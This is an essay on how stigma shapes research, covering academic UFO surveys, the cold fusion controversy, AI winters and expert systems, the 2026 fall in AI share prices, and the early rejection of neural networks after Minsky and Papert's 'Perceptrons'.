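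In 2023, Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell surveyed a wider group, sending an anonymous questionnaire to nearly 40,000 tenured and tenure-track faculty in 14 disciplines at 144 research universities. By then the American government had renamed the subject "unidentified anomalous phenomena" (UAP), and Congress had held its first hearings on it in 50 years. According to the University of Virginia's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They've Had Strange Sightings* (2023), 18.9 per cent of respondents said that they or someone close to them had observed something that might fit the government's definition of UAP, and another 8.7 per cent said maybe. One respondent, who had once told people about two sightings, wrote that "they thought I was crazy or lying – so now I'm silent". Others wrote that stigma had kept them from sharing such experiences, according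 to a passage from the paper quoted by Courthouse News.

About 96 per cent of the faculty did not answer the survey. The university counted 1,549 replies, while Live Science's *The government is very serious about UFOs* gives 1,460. Inverse points out that people with a prior interest or a sighting of their own were more likely to respond, and that sceptics probably stayed away. Fourteen professors wrote to check that the survey wasn't spam, and one called the email insulting. The survey therefore shows that a good number of professors have an interest they would rather not mention at work, but not what share of American academics have seen something strange or want the subject studied.

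In Live Science, the UAP researcher Darrell Evans reports that roughly 28 per cent of faculty in a 2024 follow-up study said they might vote against a colleague's tenure for conducting UAP research, even if they thought the topic deserved study. The true figure could be higher if curious people were again more likely to respond. But these faculty said only that they might vote that way, and a professor could also do so because she thinks a junior colleague's project is unlikely to produce results. An independent NASA panel named the shortage of good data and stigma as the biggest obstacles to learning more about UAP.

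Evans found in the surveys that faculty thought competitive grants for UAP research would do more than anything else to bring them into the subject. No U.S. federal science agency offers such grants. In Germany, the University of Würzburg formally accepted UAP as a research subject in 2022.

Astronomers who look for technosignatures, meaning signs of technology on other worlds, also keep away from ufology. Their field has long struggled with what people in it call the "giggle factor". According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), they do not want ufology's bad name as well.

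Job security seems to protect people less than one would expect. According to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds*, tenure made little difference to whether the psychology professors in Clark and colleagues' survey feared repercussions for stating controversial views. A tenured professor can keep her job and still lose friends, invitations and influence, the last of which is the only thing Morris's adviser has to lose.

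### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. They had loaded palladium, a metal that soaks up hydrogen, with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and they said the apparatus gave off far more heat than chemistry could explain. Fleischmann had consulted a family friend, the journalist Clive Cookson, beforehand, and Price records that Cookson advised against the press conference.

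Many laboratories tried to reproduce the heat and failed. One group examined Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment and found no sign of fusion. Within a year John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had published an editorial bidding the subject a "not fond" farewell.

Physicists had strong reasons for doubt besides the failed replications. Deuterium nuclei repel each other and normally fuse only at enormous temperatures or when driven together at high speed. About half of these reactions release a neutron, so ordinary deuterium fusion producing one watt of heat would release close to a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give anyone nearby a lethal dose. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, so if the heat was nuclear, it came from a process nobody had seen before.

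Price objects to how people treated later claims of cold fusion, not to the doubts of 1989. He argues that a failure to replicate is always provisional, so a careful report of success should interest people. Instead, they dismiss it because they "know" cold fusion is pseudoscience, since the replications failed in 1989. The old failures become a reason not to look at evidence that might overturn them. Few people point this out because defending the field looks like joining it. In terms of Morris's model, speaking favourably about cold fusion is the announcement that only a biased adviser is expected to make.

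Price gives several examples. Two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for low-temperature reactions in 2015, and a plasma-physics journal declined even to send their paper to reviewers. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory, said people who had worked on cold fusion considered it "a career ender". Many researchers now call it "low-energy nuclear reactions". When a NASA team reported in 2020 that it had fused deuterium inside a metal, one of its physicists, Lawrence Forsley, insisted that this was not cold fusion, though he had long belonged to the cold fusion community. Forsley had a technical reason, since the team used energetic photons to start the reactions, but Price thinks the team was also protecting itself.

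### Price's bets on Andrea Rossi

In 2011 an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, announced that his "E-Cat" reactor was producing useful amounts of heat by cold fusion. The same year, a team of physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Price and a physicist friend bet a dinner on which claim was less improbable. The friend chose the neutrinos because respectable scientists had measured them, while Rossi was a lone engineer with a chequered past. Price chose Rossi because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, whereas Rossi's claim required only an unknown way to release energy that certainly exists inside nuclei. A badly connected optical cable turned out to have caused the neutrino result, so the scientists' reputations had been a poor guide to whether it was right.

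By 2015 Price thought cold fusion was on its way into the mainstream. Physicists from Sweden and Italy had tested Rossi's device and reported more heat than any chemical process could explain, and an American company, Industrial Heat, had backed Rossi. Several critics then bet against Price at long odds. Price would win if, within three years, Rossi or Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy, a California company, produced evidence that their technology more likely than not generated substantial excess heat. Three judges would settle any dispute over the result.

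Rossi's year-long test of a one-megawatt plant ended in 2016 with a very favorable report from the appointed expert. Industrial Heat didn't believe the report and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, the case produced many embarrassing documents, and the parties settled in 2017. Price gave up on Rossi and acknowledged evidence of dishonesty. In March 2019 he still thought Brillouin's claims were much more likely to be true than false, because an experienced tester at the laboratory SRI International had reported excess heat of several watts.

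The judges, all physicists, ruled against Price on both devices a few months later. They were more sympathetic to his weaker claim that the field deserved serious attention. He had suggested that a 5 per cent chance of being right would be enough to justify that attention. He had been far too optimistic about the two devices, which is a reason for caution about his later estimates. In 2022 he gave at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company developing heat sources of this kind.

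### The case that cold fusion deserved its neglect

Price's critics mostly accepted that an unlikely idea can deserve attention when the possible benefit is large, but they thought cold fusion was too unlikely to qualify. The science writer Philip Ball, a former editor at *Nature*, classed it as "pathological science", along with N-rays, a form of radiation that French physicists thought they had discovered in 1903. In such cases the effect is hard to detect and conflicts with what people already know, and its supporters explain away each failed test with a new excuse. Ball wrote in 2019 that no convincing evidence had appeared since the original failures.

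Price replies that the leading journals had made it hard to publish positive results in them. That is a fair point about *Nature*, which had campaigned against the claim, but the field had some support from naval laboratories, SRI and groups in Italy and Japan, which worked on it for years. Yet ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, concluded in 2021 that there was still no widely accepted experiment that produced the effect on demand, and no sound theory of it. An effect large enough to heat buildings should have been easier to demonstrate.

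The best evidence that experts who examined the research did not simply dismiss it comes from a 2004 review by the US Department of Energy. A third of the 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions, including one who was completely convinced. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals to settle specific questions. Researchers in the field complain that they never received the funding.

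The physics and the failed replications are enough to explain why most physicists disbelieve in cold fusion, but they don't fully explain why trying to check it is considered a career ender. Some of the danger is ordinary, since years without a publishable result would hurt anyone's career. The rest comes from the reputation trap, which could exist even if cold fusion doesn't.

### What the new experiments found

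Google began funding a re-examination of cold fusion around 2015 and spent $10 million on it. The work stayed out of public view until *Nature* published the results in 2019. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, led the paper, with colleagues from institutions including MIT and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

"Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion" reports no evidence of the effects that Fleischmann and Pons claimed. The researchers also failed to create the material conditions that advocates consider most favourable, and concluded that the 1989 debunking was perhaps premature. In a separate experiment, they surrounded a negatively charged palladium wire with a plasma of deuterium ions and detected a low level of fusion. This does not support the 1989 claim, because the voltage drives the ions into the metal. The project also produced better instruments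 for measuring heat and new knowledge of metals loaded with hydrogen.

Google's name made it easier for others to follow. Gotzmer said the *Nature* paper had prompted his laboratory to assemble a group of Navy, Army and civilian laboratories to test the effect. The European Union gave two consortia a total of about €9.7 million for 2020 to 2024. In 2021, ARPA-E held a workshop on how to break what it called a stalemate, in which researchers could not get funding without convincing evidence, which they could not produce without funding. In 2023 it awarded $10 million to eight projects to test whether such reactions occur at all, without endorsing the claim that they do.

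In 2025 Berlinguette's group published *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*, again in *Nature*. The researchers fired deuterium ions into a palladium target, which causes some fusion by well-understood means, and counted the neutrons. They then used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into the palladium from the other side, and the fusion rate rose by about 15 per cent. Chemistry had measurably changed the rate of a nuclear reaction, in the same metal as the 1989 experiment and with a similar loading method. But the fusion depended on the ion beam, the apparatus consumed vastly more energy than it released, and the group did not report unexplained heat.

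These experiments have made it respectable to study how deuterium behaves inside metals, though none of them establishes what Fleischmann and Pons claimed. Berlinguette felt secure enough to list cold fusion by name among his laboratory's interests. He told Ball that he had known too little about the subject in 2015 to have an opinion, and that it had seemed irresponsible not to take another look.

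## How overpromising cost artificial intelligence its credit

Artificial intelligence lost credibility more slowly than cold fusion, which was discredited within a year over one claim that other laboratories could not reproduce. AI researchers had working programs, but some of them had promised far more than the programs could do, and in the mid-1960s their sponsors began to check those promises.

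In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. He expected them to match the brain's ability to solve problems within a decade. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes the forecast in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). In 1975, when that decade had already passed, Simon shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

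The way governments paid for AI encouraged such promises. The research needed large, expensive computers and produced almost nothing that anyone could sell, so a few laboratories depended on a few official sponsors. The largest was ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It gave money to well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or asking for specific results. According to Haigh, the field's health depended on persuading such sponsors that spectacular success was imminent. Researchers in computer graphics and databases also made over-optimistic forecasts in those years but, unlike AI's founders, they eventually met and surpassed them.

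### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of chosen sentences, and American agencies then paid for about a decade of research, mostly on translating Russian. In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation got the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee, known as ALPAC.

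The ALPAC committee first asked whether the government needed machine translation. *Language and Machines* (1966) reports that about 500 translators in Washington were registered as looking for work, while the employment service had no request for a full-time translator. Studies also indicated that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

Machine translation also did badly on speed and cost, according to the findings reviewed in *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996). The US Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, compared with at least 65 for outside contractors, mainly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected machine output as for a good human translation, so the committee calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It concluded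 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to.

The committee also printed recent output from four systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences read better. Hutchins considers this unfair, since the 1954 program was built for those sentences, while the later systems, two of them still experimental, were given text they had not been prepared for. He is right, but the comparison also shows how the sponsors came to expect too much. They had seen a machine translate sentences chosen for it and assumed that it would soon translate other text as well.

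The report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins writes that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful", something to keep quiet about. The committee had found no urgent need for machine translation and no practical system in sight, but it agreed that research should continue "in the name of science". The public and other scientists took away only the broader conclusion that machine translation was hopeless.

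In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's science policy committee, relayed a concern that the report, read in isolation, could also end support for computational linguistics, the wider use of computers to study language. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, therefore added a statement recommending $2.5 to $3 million a year for that work.

ALPAC caused only part of the decline. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and projects at three other universities had closed by 1964, while one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. When Nelson (1967) described the report in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects. Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to doubt them, but faults it for considering only the needs of American scientists and officials. One of the four systems the committee sampled was probably a forerunner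 of Systran, which the European Commission was using by 1990. In the late 1980s, IBM began to get impressive translations from statistical methods, which relied on large collections of text instead of hand-written grammar rules.

### James Lighthill's report

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. Lighthill was an eminent expert on fluid flow who had never worked in AI, and he gave himself two months. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists. Lighthill listed machine translation among the field's disappointments, citing the American review of 1966 as proof.

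Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and category C was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. Category B, for "bridge", covered robots and general problem-solving programs, which were supposed to connect the other two. He found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and much less in B. He reasoned that without a working bridge, A belonged with engineering and C with biology, and the council might have no single field of AI to support.

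Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at every step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps, and a faster computer only gets it a step or two further. He observed that programs did well only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. He also criticized the field's forecasts. Respected scientists had just written to him predicting machines more intelligent than people by 2000, and he thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with the results before judging the new ones.

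The historian Jon Agar, who has read Lighthill's papers, doubts that broken promises fully explain the verdict. In *What is science for?* (2020), he argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. That principle counted against Category B work. Agar also shows that the council gave the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite strong" and mentions worries about cost, and the Edinburgh researchers were pressing for an American computer. Haigh says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Agar quotes a 1982 letter in which Lighthill was pleased that the atmosphere his report created had let the university carry on with AI while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

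The council's influence doesn't make the conclusions wrong. Robots of the time needed large amounts of computing to tell apart objects of obviously different shapes, and nobody seriously disputed that. John McCarthy objected in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill's categories left out AI's own scientific aim, which was to study how problem-solving works in general, whether or not the results helped engineers or biologists.

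Lighthill left out a summary because he believed such a report was useful only to people who read all of it. Martin Lam, a retired civil servant, thinks it had the most effect on people who hadn't read all of it. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) compares the research boards he had sat on to a jury. Their members often had no opinion about a proposal and were grateful when someone expressed a strong one. A report that everyone knew was unfavourable to AI was enough to tip such a board towards refusal. According to an introduction to the online edition of the report, Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

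Lam checked the forecasts and judged that Lighthill had got more right than wrong. Machines could read print, as Lighthill had expected, and in 1990 no product could yet recognise continuous speech. He had been too pessimistic about machine translation, and had underestimated how far human knowledge and shortcuts could limit the combinatorial explosion. He had good reason to be sceptical about robots in 1972, but a board that rejected an unrelated AI proposal because of his report's reputation was not applying his argument.

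### Whether AI had a winter in the 1970s

The usual history has two AI winters. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and links the earlier one to Lighthill's report and to cuts at DARPA. Haigh denies that the earlier one happened.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also grew steadily more common in Google's collection of digitised books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period usually remembered as a golden age. In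 1979 American researchers founded their own association, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. That would have hurt MIT and Stanford most, regardless of what anyone in Washington thought of Lighthill. People from MIT and Stanford gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the field came to remember their decline as its own.

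These figures measure interest in AI, but the older account is mainly about money, and Haigh gives no series for funding. Joining SIGART took much less commitment than paying for a laboratory, and a book that ridicules AI raises the count of the phrase as much as one that praises it. Some of the growth may also have come from the expansion of computing in general. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in the early 1970s and 15,121 ten years later, which is almost as fast a rise as SIGART's. Even so, SIGART nearly tripled its membership in five years, when it should have struggled to attract new members if the field's name had become an embarrassment. American membership is little guide to Britain, where the evidence for a loss of confidence is much better. The 1970s therefore look like a British AI winter and a period of scarce funding for a few American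 laboratories, while AI grew elsewhere in the United States.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's rules of thumb to a narrow task. It stores these as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate part, the inference engine, looks for rules whose conditions match the case and chains their conclusions together. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built one of the best known, Mycin, to diagnose blood infections.

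Expert systems seemed to answer Lighthill's criticism, since each relied on detailed knowledge of one problem. They also made commercial sense. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON, which initially had 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into complete and workable sets of computer parts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh notes that nearly every textbook and magazine article on expert systems told the story of XCON.

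After Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer, Feigenbaum campaigned to present it as a grave economic threat to the United States. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promising Congress direct military uses such as self-driving vehicles. By 1985, companies were putting about $1 billion a year into expert systems, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

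But the systems still needed experts to maintain them. When DEC's products changed, the rules had to change too, and Lam reports that by 1990 XCON and a companion system were approaching 20,000 to 30,000 rules. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $150,000 a year each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, so the systems probably still saved DEC money. Few other companies had a problem on that scale. They had bought software to save on scarce specialists, then had to hire even scarcer ones to maintain it, at wages the boom had driven up.

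Senator adds that the systems gave unreliable answers to cases at the edge of their rules, handled uncertainty badly and couldn't learn. Some solved the wrong problem. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed well saved little time. Companies that sold "shells", inference engines without rules, found that customers mostly needed the rules, which were the expensive part. Cheaper general-purpose machines also displaced the special computers built to run Lisp, the usual AI programming language, and the market for them collapsed in 1987.

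Like artificial intelligence, relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began as a bold idea of disputed practicality. They came out of university and company laboratories, researchers won Turing Awards for work on them, and start-ups with academic founders brought them to market. But ordinary companies could run them, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Academic ambition and eager investors did not doom a technology if customers could use what they bought. Oracle later added rule-based processing to its software as one feature among many.

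### The forecast of 1984

In 1984, while the boom was still growing, the AAAI held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether it would end badly. The discussion was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years, which he said some people were calling the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists then feared. He added that he didn't think this, or even a milder version, was likely.

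In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh treats the scenario as a prediction that had entirely come true by 1989. It was certainly right about the general direction of events, but only partly right about the details.

| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its effort to high-performance computing. Its speech recognition work went well. |
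| Japan's Fifth Generation goes nowhere and the government leaves computing at once | The project was well behind its goals by late 1988, but Lam found it continuing steadily in 1990. |
| Every start-up fails | Sales slumped. Yet Senator records that Carnegie Group and Inference lasted until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999, and Teknowledge until at least 2007. |
| All the large companies lose interest | Many did, though DEC still had its 59 staff in 1989 and some multinationals kept up selected research. |
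| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get. Established professors mostly stayed, and AI courses continued. |
| Everyone hurriedly renames their projects | Some company groups continued under other names. |

Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the press was irrelevant. He described how disappointment might spread from large companies to the government. The companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject, he said, and those groups would produce less than their employers expected. The companies' presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, rather than to the research managers at ARPA, and government money would dry up.

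The commercial half of this prediction came true, largely for the reason he gave. The complaints at the Pentagon are harder to confirm. Haigh's account of DARPA's retreat mentions disappointing projects and the budget cuts of the Reagan years but no angry executives, and DARPA could see without their complaints that the vehicle didn't work.

Other panellists were less pessimistic. Ron Ohlander, of DARPA, thought there would be many failures but enough successes to keep the government paying. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed buyers would give up on the technology. He thought a customer who got something helpful, though less than he had hoped for, would simply become better informed. DEC had behaved that way, but it had a system that worked, and McDermott underestimated how unusual that was.

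### How the real winter shows up

Haigh and the older historians agree that a winter followed. *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh's next column, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in books as at its peak, and "expert systems" had fallen faster. Haigh also notes that no Turing Award went to work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

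Attendance is probably the best of these measures, since attending a conference takes time and money. It still exaggerates the scientific decline, because the meetings of the mid-1980s had begun to resemble trade fairs, and some of the people who stopped coming had been there to sell software or find a job.

The Turing Awards are much weaker evidence, because dating winters by them would put the winters in the wrong decades. The awards come years after the work, as Haigh himself says. AI had an even longer gap between awards, from 1975 to 1994, which covers the growth of the 1970s and the entire expert systems boom. Feigenbaum received his in 1994, after the market for expert systems had collapsed.

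Google's word counts come from a collection in English, so they can miss trends in other countries. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Korean researchers could read the same technical results as Americans, so those results alone can't explain why Americans became discouraged. A count of the words "artificial intelligence" also falls when people continue the same research under another name.

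### Dropping the name

McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to avoid association with cybernetics, an older study of control in animals and machines. He later wrote that he had not wanted to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or to have to argue with him. During the 1980s boom, promoters often used "expert systems" as a less controversial label than AI.

Britain returned to artificial intelligence under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Officials and researchers adopted the name at a review meeting in September 1982, and the work became part of the Alvey Programme, the government's large computing initiative. The timing, after nearly ten years of lost confidence, suggests that the old name had become a liability, but there is no record here of anyone choosing the new one for that reason. The new name also described the work fairly well,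 and nobody seems to have hidden the connection to AI, since the official reviewer of that part of the programme counted the growth of the academic AI community among its benefits.

In American companies the change went further. In the 1980s, people used "expert system" for almost any program that automated a process with encoded rules. In the 1990s, vendors sold the same basic idea as "business logic". This change also had an ordinary commercial reason, since companies were moving to networks of smaller computers and vendors wanted a term to match. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, mostly developed under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, because mainstream AI had already excluded them.

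John Markoff, who covered technology for the New York Times, reported in October 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared being seen as "wild-eyed dreamers". Senator likewise describes research proposals that used terms such as "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Neither writer says how common this was.

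Relabelling protected the researchers, but it probably prolonged the field's bad reputation. IBM's speech recognition group, whose statistical methods underlie later dictation software, did not regard its work as AI. Rule-based programs remained in use in companies and in network security, where few people thought of them as AI either. Because the failures of the 1980s were still called AI and many later successes went by other names, an outsider who judged the field by the projects still called AI would have thought it weaker than it was.

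### Language models and the share fall of 2026

Ted Senator, an AI researcher, compared large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, with expert systems for the AAAI's 2026 conference because he thought his colleagues had forgotten the expert systems boom. Large language models dominate the field even more than expert systems did. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the association's 2022 conference, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024. He cites an MIT project's finding that 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing.

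He describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment" the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, research funding disappears and people avoid the name, as they did with expert systems. In "realism", the ending he hopes for, the excitement subsides slowly and the technology becomes one useful tool among others. In "explosion" the expectations turn out to be justified.

Senator's comparison is better as a list of warning signs than as a forecast, because we can't estimate the odds from one earlier boom. The technologies also differ. Expert systems failed because people had to write and maintain every rule by hand, whereas a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Language models also don't depend on special computers from a few small firms. Senator wrote shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

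In the autumn of 2026 the share prices of AI companies fell sharply. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres.

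None of those worries is about whether the technology works, and investors can reasonably believe both that the models are remarkable and that the companies have overspent on them. Nineteen days later OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, confirmed one of the solutions. Readers can accept that proof without trusting OpenAI, whereas Simon's readers in 1960 had only his word to go on.

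The fall in share prices therefore differs from a loss of scientific credit, but it could do some of the same damage. The disappointed executives Schank described could hurt research only by going to the Pentagon. Senator notes that many AI researchers have since moved from universities to companies. An executive there who needs to save money can cut their budgets directly, even without doubting their results.

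## How neural networks were shut out and came back

The language models behind the current AI boom are neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. Researchers turned away from neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and the late 1990s. The first time, most of the field preferred symbolic AI, in which researchers program intelligence as explicit rules and logic.

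In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by Frank Rosenblatt, to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had not built the machine yet and simulated it on an IBM computer. The program correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or right of its field of view. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

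The demonstration was less impressive than it sounded. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains that the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it could not have told squares from triangles of the same size scattered across both sides of the grid. Rosenblatt admitted such limits openly, and his 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems. He also complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had contributed to the excitement, writing in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas.

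Rosenblatt's rivals in symbolic AI made claims at least as large as his, including Herbert Simon's forecasts of 1960. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, whose robot the article described, told Olazaran that much of the article was rubbish but that his group "got a lot of notoriety from it", and Olazaran thinks it helped them raise money. Popular histories often blame Rosenblatt's hype for the later reaction against him, but if exaggeration had been enough to ruin an approach, symbolic AI should have suffered too.

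### What Minsky and Papert proved

A unit in a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. When the machine gives a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights performs a task correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. But for some tasks no such setting exists.

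The simplest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, each combination of inputs sets a condition:

| First input | Second input | Should it fire? | Condition with one layer of weights | Condition with an extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | 0 ≤ t | 0 ≤ t |
| On | Off | Yes | w₁ > t | w₁ > t |
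| Off | On | Yes | w₂ > t | w₂ > t |
| On | On | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t | w₁ + w₂ + v ≤ t |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ must exceed t. But the fourth condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most t. No choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions, so training cannot find one.

Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, as the last column shows. The unit fires only when both inputs are on, so the weight v of its connection to the output appears only in the fourth condition. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, t = 0.5 and v = −2, the total in the last row is zero and all four conditions hold.

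All of this was known before 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used XOR as an example in a 1961 review, and he knew that extra layers solved it. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) added a theory of how much of a picture such a machine has to process at once. The machines it studied already had hidden units, as the definitions in Liu's *reading perceptron book* show. But Minsky and Papert wanted each hidden unit to depend on only a small part of the picture, because combining simple observations is of little use if one of them has to cover the whole picture.

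They proved that this restriction rules out parity, which means telling whether the number of lit points is odd. Rosenblatt's first machine had 400 sensors, and each hidden unit was connected to at most 40. Suppose a machine computes parity with each unit connected to at most k of the 400 sensors. Rearranging the lit points doesn't change their number, so the machine's total, averaged over every rearrangement, still falls on the correct side of the threshold. That average depends only on n, the number of lit points, and is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. As n goes from 0 to 400, the right answer switches 400 times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold 400 times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so at least one unit must be connected to all 400 sensors.

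Minsky and Papert also showed that a machine whose units each see only a small part of a figure can't tell whether the figure is in one piece. They drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone would join the pieces, but changing both ends would leave the figure in two pieces. If no unit can see both ends, the effects of the two changes add up, which leads to the same impossible conditions as in XOR.

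These theorems are correct, but they do not show whether networks with several layers of adjustable weights can learn. On that question, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They had some reason for pessimism. Researchers knew that such networks could represent harder tasks, but nobody had found a good rule for adjusting the hidden weights.

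David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people are also bad at parity. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This was a good answer if the perceptron was a model of human perception, but it was less convincing to an engineer, who could program an ordinary computer to count the dots. Block's stronger point was that perceptron researchers had studied the simplest machine as a starting point, and Minsky and Papert had judged the whole approach by it.

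### Why people took the question as closed

By the time the book appeared, few people were left to argue with it. Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for neural networks in 1966 and moved to robots controlled by symbolic programs. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main projects, was successfully applying his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. He told Olazaran that the book's results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had worked on, but he did not return to the field to make that case. The book can't have driven these groups out, though Minsky had been making many of its arguments at conferences since the late 1950s.

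Rosenblatt continued his research with little money. The Office of Naval Research rarely paid for large projects, and he never persuaded ARPA to support one. A requirement for direct military relevance, added to the defence budget in 1970, made funding even harder to get. A Cornell colleague said his grants "melted like summer snow". He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

Symbolic AI had ARPA's support, the best access to computers and control of the main publications. The most important early collection of AI papers, from 1963, left out neural networks because its editors considered progress on them "barely discernible". Concern about funding was also one of the motives for *Perceptrons*. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research, and said that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting funds. Even past work in the field was a handicap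 for Rosen, who needed 18 months to two years to persuade ARPA to fund his robot project, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

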